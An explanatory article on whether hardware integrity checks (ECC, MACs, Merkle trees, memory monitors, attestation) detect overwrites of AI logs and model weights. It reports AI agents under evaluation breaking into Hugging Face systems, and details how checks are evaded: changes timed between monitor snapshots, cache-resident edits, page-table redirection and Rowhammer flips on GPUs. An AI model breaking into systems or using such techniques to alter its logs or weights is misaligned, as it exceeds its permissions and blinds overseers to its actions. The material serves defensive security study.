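# Can hardware tell when software overwrites a record? What integrity mechanisms detect in AI logs and model weights

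## What would hardware need in order to notice that a record was overwritten?

Computers store records as patterns of bits in memory chips and on disks, and software changes a record by writing new bits over the old ones. Engineers have built integrity checks into memory, disks, processors and dedicated security chips to detect accidental or unauthorized changes to stored data. Some repair a single bit that flipped by accident. A few can detect a deliberate edit by the machine's own administrator, but most of the checks in an ordinary server do not.

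The two kinds of record that matter most for AI are logs and model weights. A log is a running list of events, such as the files an AI system opened or the commands it issued, that people later consult as evidence of what the system did. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produced and that determine what the system will do. Both are recorded state, meaning stored data that others rely on as a true account. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications. It applies this definition to weights, training data and the surrounding infrastructure, and includes tamper-proof logging among the defences.

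In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, according to an article in Infosecurity Magazine that autumn. Outside investigators later reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The accuracy of such counts depends on the underlying records, and some agents can write to the places where such records are stored. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agents and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process input, which leaves a log file within the agent's reach poorly protected from the agent.

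Hardware notices an overwrite if it produces some output (a refused write, an error, a failed comparison) that it would not have produced after a legitimate write, and if that output reaches someone who relies on the record. Overwriting means replacing stored data with other data, whether through an ordinary write or a physical disturbance of the memory. Under these definitions, the common claim that hardware will not notice when software overwrites a record can be true for one combination of record, writer and hardware and false for another.

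### What reaches the hardware when software writes

When a program stores a value, the processor receives an instruction, a numeric address and the value. Each running program has its own range of addresses, as Jacob, Casey and Melaragno describe, and the processor translates these into locations in physical memory using the page table, a list that the operating system maintains. The page table also holds permissions, so a program may be allowed to write to one page of memory but only read another. If the write is permitted, the memory controller, the circuit that drives the memory chips, receives a physical address and a block of data. A disk receives a block number, the data and a write command.

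The permission check is the only test in this sequence, and software sets the permissions. Most processors have at least two operating modes. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes a privileged mode, in which software can execute every machine instruction and access every storage location, and an unprivileged mode, in which it can use only a subset of each. Privileged software includes the operating system's kernel, the firmware that starts the machine, and the hypervisor, which runs several operating systems side by side. On an ordinary server, nothing else blocks a write from the kernel.

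The address, the value and the permission don't show whether the value is true. Shirey limits data integrity to the constancy of data values and uses a separate term, correctness integrity, for the correctness of the information they represent. Checking correctness integrity requires comparing that information with the world. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge page about Clark and Wilson's security model for businesses, gives the example of a stock list, which someone can check by counting the stock. A memory controller can't make that check because it has access only to the list.

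### A reference, a moment and a place out of reach

To notice that a record was overwritten, hardware needs a reference value to compare it with, representing either an earlier state of the record or a version that somebody approved. A full copy would work, but designers usually prefer something shorter, and their choice limits which changes the check can detect. Shirey gives the example of a single parity bit, which records whether a block contains an odd or even number of ones. It detects a change only when an odd number of bits change.

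The hardware also has to make the comparison at some point, whether on every read, when the machine starts, or when an auditor asks. A change made after one check goes undetected until the next, and the next check will miss it if an intruder has already restored the original. Frequent checks slow the machine. Suh, Clarke and colleagues, in *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Integrity Checking*, simulated processors that verify memory on each access and others that keep a running summary of all reads and writes and verify it later. With infrequent verification, the running summary slowed programs by less than 5% in most cases and 15% in the worst. Checking each access could slow them by more than 50% on processors with small caches. However, when a check of the running summary fails, it shows that something in the sequence went wrong but not which operation.

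Finally, the reference must be stored, and the comparison run, where the writer cannot reach them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains this with an analogy from aviation. A crew may keep its logbook honestly, but anyone who relies on the logbook has to trust the crew. The flight recorder, by contrast, is sealed by the manufacturer and opened by an independent investigator. Computer systems imitate this arrangement in several ways, including attestation. Under the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a separate verifier appraises evidence that a machine supplies about itself.

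Of the three requirements, the place is the easiest for designers to leave unmet. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in its own audit log. The log's linked hashes reveal accidental damage and unprivileged edits, but an administrator who controls both the log and its verifier can rewrite the entries and recompute the links unless a second party holds the latest hash.

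### Hashes, authentication codes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from data, such that finding other data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. If the reference hash is safe, comparing it with a newly computed hash reveals a change of even one bit in a very large file. But because anyone can compute a hash, an intruder who can write to both the file and a hash stored beside it can alter the file and replace the hash with one that matches.

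A message authentication code (MAC) closes this gap with a secret key. For each block of memory, the processor computes

MAC = H<sub>K</sub>(data, address)

where H is a hash function and K a key that never leaves the chip. The MAC can sit in ordinary memory beside the data, because an intruder without the key cannot compute a matching code for altered data. Including the address stops the intruder from copying a valid block to a different location. An old block with its old MAC still passes, however. As Suh and colleagues point out, a valid MAC guarantees that the processor once stored the block, and leaves open whether a newer one has since replaced it. Adding a version number does not help by itself, since, as *MGX* (2020) notes in its design for accelerator memory, an attacker can restore the data, the version number and the MAC together.

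The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The public key can't be used to forge a signature, whereas anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one. Signatures therefore suit records that pass between organizations, such as a weights file that one company publishes and another runs. Like a MAC, a signature doesn't show whether a record is current, so a signature on last year's weights remains valid this year.

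One remedy is to keep a reference for every block inside the processor, where no intruder can replace it. In *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Authentication*, Elbaz, Champagne and colleagues (2009) calculated that with a 128-bit hash for each 512-bit block, one gigabyte of memory needs 256 megabytes of storage on the processor chip. They considered this too much even for high-end processors.

A Merkle tree reduces the on-chip storage to a single value. Take four blocks of data, V<sub>1</sub> to V<sub>4</sub>, and let the dot mean joining two pieces end to end:

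h<sub>1</sub> = h(V<sub>1</sub> · V<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>2</sub> = h(V<sub>3</sub> · V<sub>4</sub>)

root = h(h<sub>1</sub> · h<sub>2</sub>)

The root stays on the chip and everything else is stored in ordinary memory. Suppose an intruder alters V<sub>3</sub>. When the processor next reads that block, it also fetches V<sub>4</sub>, hashes the two together and gets a value different from h<sub>2</sub>. If the intruder has also replaced h<sub>2</sub>, the check fails one level up, because h<sub>1</sub> and the false h<sub>2</sub> no longer hash to the root. The check also fails if the intruder restores an older V<sub>3</sub> along with its older h<sub>2</sub>, because the root changed when the processor last updated the block.

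A tree in which each node has m children needs log<sub>m</sub>(N) checks per read for N blocks. With two children per node, a gigabyte split into 64-byte blocks needs 24 checks. Early designs slowed a processor by up to a factor of ten, but keeping recently verified hashes in the processor's cache often brought the performance loss below 25%.

The table compares how well these checks work against an intruder who can write anywhere in ordinary memory but has neither the key nor access to the inside of the chip. Elbaz and colleagues call the three substitutions spoofing, splicing and replay.

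| Check | Invented data | Valid block from another address | Older block from the same address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside the data | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| MAC over the data only | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| MAC over data and address | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Merkle tree with its root on the chip | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Even the mechanism in the last row cannot detect when software running on the same processor alters a log through the normal write path. On every legitimate write, the processor recomputes the hashes above the block and replaces the root, so later checks accept the altered log as valid. Elbaz and colleagues accordingly define memory authentication as the ability to verify that data read from an address is the data last written there.

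To detect overwrites by the operating system, the hardware must further restrict who may update the tree. In one design that Elbaz and colleagues survey, the tree covers only the memory of one protected application and changes only while that application runs, so a write to that memory by the operating system counts as corruption. But the operating system still controls the page table and can redirect a read to a different, genuine block. If the tree is arranged by physical address, the check passes on the wrong block and reports no error. Arranging the tree by the application's virtual addresses prevents this but takes considerably more memory.

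### Four properties that people confuse

Freedom from accidental error is the weakest of the four. Cyclic redundancy checks, which Shirey describes as suited to accidental changes, provide it, as do the error-correcting codes in server memory. Both guard against noise and failing parts, but neither reveals a deliberate overwrite, because the new data gets a new, correct code.

Integrity in the stricter sense covers intentional changes too. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a definition that requires data to change only in a specified and authorized manner. Hardware can enforce this only if someone has turned "authorized" into a rule that a circuit can apply, such as "only this program may write here". Without such a rule, it has no basis for distinguishing one permitted write from another.

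Freshness is the guarantee that data is the latest version written. XOM, an early secure-processor design, provided much of what integrity requires but not freshness. It encrypted data and attached a hash before sending it to memory, but Suh and colleagues observed that it would not detect a memory that kept the first value written to an address and ignored all later ones. *Opal* (2026), a memory system for personal AI, proves integrity and freshness separately, and its freshness proof also requires an up-to-date counter.

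Completeness applies to logs and means that every event that should be in the log was recorded. A hash covers only the entries that exist, so an unrecorded event leaves nothing to compare. The Infosecurity Magazine article makes a similar point that an organization's logging standards do not prove that it captured the relevant actions.

All four conditions can hold for a record that was wrong from the start. This matters especially for weights, because Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the primary route for attacks on AI integrity. The poisoning happens before anyone hashes the finished model, so the weights will still match the hash.

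### Who does the overwriting

An ordinary program has the least power. It can write only where the operating system permits. If it tries to write elsewhere in memory, the processor detects the attempt and stops the program with a fault.

Privileged software can change the permissions. An administrator normally has this power indirectly, because the kernel carries out their requests, including requests to load new kernel code.

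Network cards and graphics processors can read and write main memory without the CPU executing a store instruction for each transfer. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that staff use to restart and update the machine remotely. It keeps running when the main operating system is down.

Someone with physical access can bypass all of this, for example by attaching a circuit between the processor and memory that returns false data. Elbaz and colleagues assume that this person can do anything to the memory and its wiring but cannot get inside the processor chip. The ladder is only a rough ranking. A technician with access to the memory modules may have no password, and a remote administrator cannot touch the wiring, so a mechanism that stops one of them may not stop the other.

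### One changed word in a log

Suppose a server's log records a request to read a confidential file as "denied", and an administrator changes the word to "allowed". The edit might correct an error, if the request succeeded after the administrator switched off a control and a fault made the log wrong. Or the original entry might have been right, and the administrator wants to make it look as though a colleague had access.

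The operating system checks whether this user has permission to write to the file, which an administrator does. The new word is one letter longer, so the editor saves the rest of the file again, shifted by one byte. The kernel puts the new text in memory pages that it is allowed to write. The memory controller computes error-correcting bits for the new contents, as it would for any other data. The disk receives block numbers and data, adds its own error-correcting code and reports success. The file system updates the time of last modification, just as it would if a program had added a routine entry.

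The next person to open the log reads "allowed", and every check succeeds because each layer computed its check value from the new text. The hardware also can't distinguish a correction from a forgery, since either would write the same bytes to the same addresses. If the server had sent each line to a second machine as soon as the program produced it, the two copies would now differ, and the administrator would need write access to that machine as well to hide the change.

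## Do memory and disks check what is written to them?

Memory and disks compute check bits when software writes data, as they did for the administrator's edit above. They compare those bits with the data only when something reads it back. Engineers designed these bits to catch errors caused by failing cells, cosmic rays and noisy cables.

A single parity bit can't show which bit flipped, so the hardware can report the error but can't repair it. The mathematician Richard Hamming solved this problem with several parity bits that cover overlapping groups of positions.

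### A Hamming code worked by hand

Take a log entry of only four bits, where 1011 stands for "denied" and 1100 for "allowed". A small Hamming code has seven positions. The data goes into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits. Each parity bit makes the number of ones even within its own group:

group 1: positions 1, 3, 5, 7

group 2: positions 2, 3, 6, 7

group 4: positions 4, 5, 6, 7

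For "denied", positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold 1, 0, 1 and 1. Group 1 has two ones, so position 1 gets a 0. Group 2 has three, so position 2 gets a 1. Group 4 has two, so position 4 gets a 0. The stored word is 0110011. An eighth bit keeps the total number of ones even. The word already has four ones, so the eighth bit is 0.

Suppose a stray particle flips the bit at position 5. On the next read, groups 1 and 4 have an odd number of ones, while group 2 still has an even number. The controller adds 1 and 4 to get 5 and flips the bit at that position back. This works because each position belongs to exactly the groups whose numbers add up to its own.

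If positions 5 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 2 fail and point to position 3, which is undamaged. The eighth bit prevents a wrong repair. A single flip would make the total number of ones odd, but here it is still even, so the controller reports an error that it can't correct. Engineers call this a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SECDED) code.

Three flips can defeat it. If positions 5, 6 and 7 all flip, only group 4 fails and the total is odd, as if only position 4 had flipped. The controller then changes position 4, which was correct, and reads the entry as 1100, or "allowed".

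Suppose that no bits flip and a program writes "allowed" over "denied". The controller computes new parity bits for 1100 and stores the same eight bits that the mistaken repair produced.

| What happens to the entry 1011 | Bits at the next read | Groups that fail | Total number of ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0110011 0 | None | Even | Reads 1011 |
| Position 5 flips | 0110111 0 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Repaired to 1011 |
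| Positions 5 and 6 flip | 0110101 0 | 1 and 2 | Even | Error reported, no repair |
| Positions 5, 6 and 7 flip | 0110100 0 | 4 | Odd | Wrongly repaired to 1100 |
| Software writes 1100 | 0111100 0 | None | Even | Reads 1100 |

The code compares the data with check bits from the last write and has no information about what the entry ought to contain.

Real codes cover larger blocks. With r parity groups there are 2<sup>r</sup> possible patterns of passes and failures. One pattern has to mean "no error", and each of the m data bits and r parity bits needs a pattern of its own, so

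2<sup>r</sup> ≥ m + r + 1

A 64-bit word of data needs seven parity bits, plus an eighth that covers the whole word. Server memory has long used this arrangement, storing 72 bits for every 64 bits of data.

### Checks on the way to a disk

A disk drive's error-correcting code covers only the data that reaches it. If a faulty cable or adapter damages a block on the way, the drive computes a correct code for the damaged block. The T10 committee, which maintains the SCSI storage standards, addressed this by adding a check value that travels with the data from the server to the drive and back. NVMe, the interface of most solid-state drives in servers, has a similar option.

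The usual format adds eight bytes to each block. Two hold a cyclic redundancy check, a short value that the hardware computes from the data. Four hold a reference tag, normally taken from the block's address, and software can use the other two for its own purposes. Devices along the route can recompute the check and report an error if the values differ. They can also use the reference tag to detect a block that ended up at the wrong address.

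Checks stored with a block don't detect a lost write, in which the drive reports success but never stores the new block. The old block is still there, and its checksum and address are still valid. Some file systems, such as ZFS, catch this by storing each block's checksum in the block that points to it.

These checks use no secret key, so an edited log line gets a valid check value like any other data and passes even with full end-to-end protection.

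### How often accidental errors get through

The checks inside a single device are not enough even for the accidents they are meant to catch. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers preserve data through crashes, summarizes two large studies of storage. The first followed 1.53 million disk drives from the storage company NetApp over 41 months and found more than 400,000 cases in which data did not match its checksum. The RAID controller, which combines several drives so that data survives the loss of one, missed 30,000 of these cases. They were found only by scrubbing, a background process that rereads stored data to look for errors. Nearline drives, a cheaper class, had ten times the corruption rate of enterprise drives.

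In the second study, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 machines in six months and found 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data, about one byte in a billion. The studies date from 2007 and 2008, so the rates may not hold for current drives. The rates also exclude any corruption that every check missed.

A faulty processor can compute a wrong number and store it with an ordinary write. The memory controller adds check bits that match the wrong number, as it did for the false log entry. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists errors during computation among the gaps in ECC, along with errors on unprotected communication paths and three or more flips in memory. The result is silent data corruption, a wrong value that no check reports. According to the summary in *Unix Tools and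 the FITO Category Mistake*, Meta found it on about 1 in 1,000 of its machines.

Such chips can pass the manufacturer's tests and then produce errors repeatedly in service. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a median of 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking for processors known to be defective, or about one per chip every 51 days. For defective machine-learning accelerators, the researchers inserted checks into thousands of real training jobs, covering 1% of the running time, and found a median of 916,000 per billion hours, or about one every 45 days. These figures describe only defective chips, but a training run that uses thousands of chips for months could easily include some.

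### Wrong values in model training

Ma, Pei and colleagues report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. To see how these errors affect a model, the researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, running every operation in the same order so that any difference in the results had to come from the hardware.

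Three of the machines showed no errors when the researchers compared individual parts of the calculation, while on the worst machine almost 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. In any training step, the error was at most 5.1% of the gradient, the set of adjustments that the step makes to the weights. The training loss, a measure of prediction error that engineers watch to see whether training is going well, looked nearly the same on all the machines. But the weights still drifted away from those on the healthy machines. One machine's weights matched the healthy ones for about 450 steps and then diverged quickly.

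Different weights did not always make a model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on the CosmosQA question set. The finished model answered none of the test questions correctly, while the healthy machine's model answered 90.79% correctly.

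The team also tried adding checksums to the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, but these did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest repeating part of the calculation on a spare machine and comparing the results. Unlike memory ECC, this provides a reference that does not come from the faulty chip.

A simpler safeguard would be to look for impossible values, such as infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an invalid result. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-center GPU while it ran 63 small programs. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced an infinity or a NaN. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events, so a code that corrects one bit would not repair most of these errors even if designers extended it to the GPU's calculations.

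Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits on a working GPU during the matrix multiplications of a small language model with 60 million parameters. Each number in these multiplications has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a fraction, which sets the finer detail. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the model's final loss, and flips in its highest bits produced NaN ("not a number") values. In a second experiment on the exponent and sign bits, every run ended with different weights from the fault-free run, even though the loss usually stayed close to normal. The researchers injected errors far more often than they occur in practice, so the results can't be used to estimate how often to expect such damage.

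They found that errors in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, mostly had brief effects, while errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did more harm. But in *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B and found that some forward-pass faults had lasting effects on training. These were faults in the query and key calculations, which determine how strongly the model relates each word to the others. Their protection method repeats those calculations and monitors others, which increases running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

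Errors that make training produce the wrong weights are hard to detect afterwards. The wrong weights have correct check bits in memory and on disk, and a cryptographic hash of the finished file would match them too.

### Rowhammer: changing memory without writing to it

ECC computes new check bits whenever data is written, even if the data came from a faulty calculation. Rowhammer changes stored data without writing to it, so the old check bits stay in place and ECC can compare the changed data against them.

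The main memory of computers and GPUs (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Reading a row repeatedly and very fast can make charge leak from cells in nearby rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker can therefore alter data in a row that their program has no permission to write. The permission check doesn't stop this because the program accesses only its own memory. Manufacturers have added a defence called Target Row Refresh, which tracks heavily used rows and restores the charge in their neighbours, but it can track only a limited number of rows.

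Researchers have known about Rowhammer on ordinary computers since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. With ECC switched off, they found eight bit flips across the four memory banks they tested. They used individual flips to change the weights of five image-recognition models. One flip reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%.

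One flipped bit could ruin a model because each weight was stored as a 16-bit number with a five-bit exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. The researchers tried four flips. The two that hit this bit each ruined all five models, while the two that hit the fraction had almost no effect. The attacker also needed to share the GPU with the victim and get the victim's weights into the vulnerable part of memory. The team made 50 attempts per model, which took about 30 minutes, and reported the worst result, although eight attempts were usually enough.

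Lin and colleagues observed only single-bit flips, all of which ECC would have corrected. The A6000 supports ECC, but it is often left off because it reduces speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by 6.25%, according to their project page. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and urged customers to enable system-level ECC in a July 2025 advisory, as reported by The Hacker News (2025). NVIDIA added that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and the settings.

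### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

That advice held for about a year. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a much more intense form of the attack on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, it reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

Some flips were too close together for SECDED to correct. The researchers counted 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes and 2 where three had. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both of the triple flips. The paper's averages imply a total of nearly 190,000 flips in the tested banks, so fewer than 1 in 200 belonged to a double or triple, and ECC could have corrected the rest. However, an attacker needs only one suitable error that ECC can't correct.

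The researchers made these counts with ECC off, so they show the errors ECC would have had to handle. They could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which they had in their own laboratory, because the cloud provider that owned the other cards didn't let customers enable it. On the A6000, across four banks, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour of hammering, and one triple flip that went undetected. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the attack as giving full control of the host computer on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

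The silent error behaved like the triple flip in the worked example. The GPU treated it as a single-bit error, flipped a fourth bit trying to repair it, and added one to its count of corrected errors, which wrongly indicated a successful repair.

NVIDIA does not publish its ECC algorithm. Lin and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that one byte of check bits covers each 16 bytes of data. A complete SECDED code for that much data would need nine check bits by the formula above, one more than a byte holds, so the real scheme probably differs in some detail.

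Detection also came late. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU stops all its programs and needs a reset, but the programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data in that time. The researchers corrupted the GPU's page tables and made the changes they needed within that window, which gave administrator rights on the host computer to an ordinary program. An attacker with those rights can edit logs or weights with ordinary writes instead of flipping bits.

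The error counts could still warn an administrator that something is wrong, but they don't identify the cause. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the A6000 set the flag that marks a card as defective and eligible for replacement. A worn-out card would set the same flag. Lin and colleagues also found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

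NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that shares computing resources for research, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as a complete defence. NVIDIA advises customers to monitor memory errors, review how they share GPUs, and combine ECC with an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

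According to the notice, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The paper supports this for the detected double errors, where the demonstrated takeover required the IOMMU to be off. With the silent triple flip, however, the researchers took over the host even with the IOMMU on. That result depends on the single silent error they found on one card, so it shows the attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

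### Data-center GPUs with HBM memory

The four vulnerable cards all use GDDR6. NVIDIA's main server GPUs for AI, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips. *GPUHammer* found no flips in an A100 with HBM2e. *GPUThor* tried the stronger attack on one gigabyte of memory in an A30, a server card with HBM2, and also found none. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA reports no flips in HBM2e cards under the GPUThor patterns.

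HBM is vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after roughly 20,000 activations of a row, compared with about 12,000 for the GDDR6 in their A6000. The server cards may have a better form of Target Row Refresh, or the attack patterns may not suit them. Some HBM also has ECC inside the memory chips, which can correct single flips before they are visible outside the chip, so a test that finds no flips on such a card can't rule out that the chip corrected some.

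The Next Web also relays a report that the takeover can still work on an A100. The GPUThor paper argues more narrowly that the A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, but still relies on SECDED-level codes, which a triple flip would get past. The researchers have not produced any bit flips, triple or otherwise, on a GPU with HBM. Neither team lists the H100 among the cards it tested. The *GPUHammer* project page describes the H100 as currently unaffected because its on-chip ECC probably hides single flips, but warns that future attacks that flip several bits at once may get through.

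## Which hardware does notice a write as it happens?

Some circuits, unlike error-correcting codes, respond to a write as it happens. Almost every modern processor includes the simplest of these circuits, which programmers routinely use to find bugs.

### Write traps inside the processor

With page protection, the operating system marks the page of memory that holds a record as read-only. When an instruction tries to store a value there, the processor halts it before the data changes and passes the address to a routine in the kernel. The routine can stop the program, or log the attempt and allow the write. A page is usually 4 kilobytes, so writes to other data on the same page also trigger the routine.

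A watchpoint covers a much smaller area. The programmer puts an address in a debug register, and the processor interrupts the program just after any instruction writes to that address. Intel and AMD server processors have four of these registers per core, each covering at most eight bytes. Together they could cover 16 two-byte model weights.

Privileged software controls both traps. The kernel can make the page writable, change a record from "denied" to "allowed" and then restore the protection. The processor raises no fault because the page was writable at the time. The kernel can also clear the debug registers. Both traps apply only to instructions that the processor executes, so neither detects a network card writing directly to memory.

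A hypervisor can enforce page protection that the kernel can't turn off, because it keeps a second page table that the kernel can't edit. But the hypervisor is also software, and Moon (2017), in *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks*, points out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in hypervisors as they become more complex. Some researchers have therefore moved the monitor onto separate hardware.

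### Copilot: reading memory from a separate card

Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) built *Copilot*, a monitor on a plug-in card with its own processor. The card reads the host computer's memory directly, without help from the host's kernel, and sends its reports to an administrator's machine over a separate cable. An intruder who controls the kernel therefore can't block the reports. If the intruder switches the host off, the card stops answering the administrator's machine, which alerts the administrator to a problem.

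Copilot looks for rootkits, programs that intruders install to hide their presence, often by changing the kernel. The card first hashes the kernel's code, the code of any loaded extensions and the system call table, which lists the address of the routine the kernel runs for each request from a program. It then repeats the hashes at intervals and reports any difference. In tests, the card detected each of 12 publicly available rootkits within 30 seconds of installation.

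If a rootkit has already altered the kernel when the card computes the first hashes, Copilot treats the altered kernel as correct.

The card also competes with the host for access to memory. When it ran continuously, a web server on the host lost 13.5% of its throughput. Longer gaps between checks reduced the cost but gave an intruder more time to make a change and undo it. If a change lasts for time t and the checks are T apart, the chance that a check falls within the change is roughly

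p = t / T, for t shorter than T

This estimate assumes that each check is instantaneous and that the intruder doesn't know when it will happen. The table lists the measured overhead next to the estimate for a change that lasts one second.

| Time between checks | Measured loss of throughput | Estimated chance of catching a one-second change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% | 3% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% | 7% |
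| 5 seconds | 3.80% | 20% |

Petroni and colleagues suggest randomizing the intervals between checks, so that an intruder can't reliably schedule changes to fall between them. They also doubt that such brief changes would be much use to someone trying to keep a rootkit hidden for weeks. Their doubt is reasonable for rootkits but less so for records, because an intruder might need to alter a model's weights only while the model answers one question, or a log only while an auditor copies it.

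The checks also take time. *Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security*, by Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, reports that hashing 100 megabytes took about 0.9 seconds on a small single-board computer. If the memory changes during that time, the hash can describe a mix of old and new data that never existed together. Malicious code can evade the check by moving from memory that hasn't been hashed yet to memory that already has.

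### Vigilare: watching the memory bus

Vigilare, which Moon describes, avoids the gaps between checks by monitoring the bus, the shared wiring that carries data between the processor, memory and other devices. A circuit called Snooper copies the traffic as it passes, discards everything except writes to addresses on a watch list, and sends those writes to Verifier, a small computer with memory that the host can't access. Without this filtering, Verifier couldn't keep up, because the bus can carry a new address and new data on every clock cycle.

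The first prototype watched about one megabyte of kernel code and tables that should never change while the machine is running. For comparison, the researchers built a second monitor that took periodic snapshots of the same memory, as Copilot does. They wrote a test rootkit that altered the system call table and restored it after a set time, between 10 milliseconds and one second, and ran it 500 times.

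Vigilare detected every change, with no measurable slowdown. At one snapshot per second, the snapshot monitor caught about half of the changes that lasted 500 milliseconds and at most 5% of those shorter than 50 milliseconds, close to what the formula above predicts. With a snapshot every 50 milliseconds, it caught all the changes that lasted longer than 50 milliseconds but reduced the host's memory bandwidth by 17.5% on average and about 40% in the worst case.

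A later version can also prevent the change. It sits between the bus and the memory controller, holds each write for one clock cycle while it checks the address, and discards any write to a protected region. A memory access took 12 cycles on the test machine, and the extra cycle did not visibly slow the machine.

The bus doesn't carry everything software writes. Many processors keep new data in a cache and send it to main memory only when they need the space. Until then, the change is in effect for every program on the processor but hasn't appeared on the bus. Moon reports that this made one of the prototypes vulnerable, because a rootkit could add itself to a list in the kernel and remove itself while the list stayed in the cache. The researchers later published a remedy.

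Vigilare also monitors physical addresses, so an intruder can redirect the page table to an altered copy and leave the monitored original untouched. Moon calls a defence against this the most urgent future work and expects it would require hardware changes.

The results come from small experimental systems, and one megabyte is tiny compared with the weights of a large model. A longer address range takes no more space on the watch list, so size alone need not be an obstacle. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because a monitor for a data-center GPU would have to keep up with memory that transfers terabytes of data per second.

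### RATA: recording the time of the last write

A monitor like Vigilare needs a second computer to receive its reports. For very small devices, such as sensors and electricity meters, *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) presents a circuit that stores only the time of the latest change.

They started from an existing method for checking such devices remotely. The owner's computer, called the verifier, sends the device a random number as a challenge. The device computes a message authentication code over the challenge and its program memory, using a key that ordinary software can't read, and sends back the result. The verifier does the same calculation with the program that should be there and compares the two results.

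With this method, someone could load altered software that reports false electricity readings, then restore the original just before the monthly check. Checking more often is expensive. On a typical 8 MHz chip, a check of 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million clock cycles, or about half a second. To be sure of catching malicious code that can do its work and erase itself within a million cycles, the device would have to leave less than a million cycles between checks. The share of its time left for useful work would then be less than

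1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 3,600,000) = 21.7%

RATA instead adds a circuit that watches the processor's own signals. A write to address x takes place when

(W<sub>en</sub> = 1 and D<sub>addr</sub> = x) or (DMA<sub>en</sub> = 1 and DMA<sub>addr</sub> = x)

W<sub>en</sub> signals that the processor is writing, and D<sub>addr</sub> is the address it is using. The second pair covers direct memory access (DMA), which lets other components access memory without going through the processor. Whenever x lies in program memory, the circuit copies the current time from a clock into a reserved location. Software can read this location, but any attempt to write to it resets the device.

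Suppose the owner installs an approved update at 9:00. An intruder replaces the program at 14:00 and restores the approved version at 14:05. When the verifier sends a challenge at 18:00, the program is correct again, so the older method would find nothing wrong. With RATA, the reserved location holds 14:05, the time of the last change. The authentication code covers this location, so the intruder can't send a false time without making the code invalid. The verifier rejects the device because the last approved update was at 9:00.

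The intruder can't avoid this by restoring the program, because restoring it is also a write. Reprogramming the chip through a cable doesn't help either, because it requires a restart, and the circuit updates the time at every restart.

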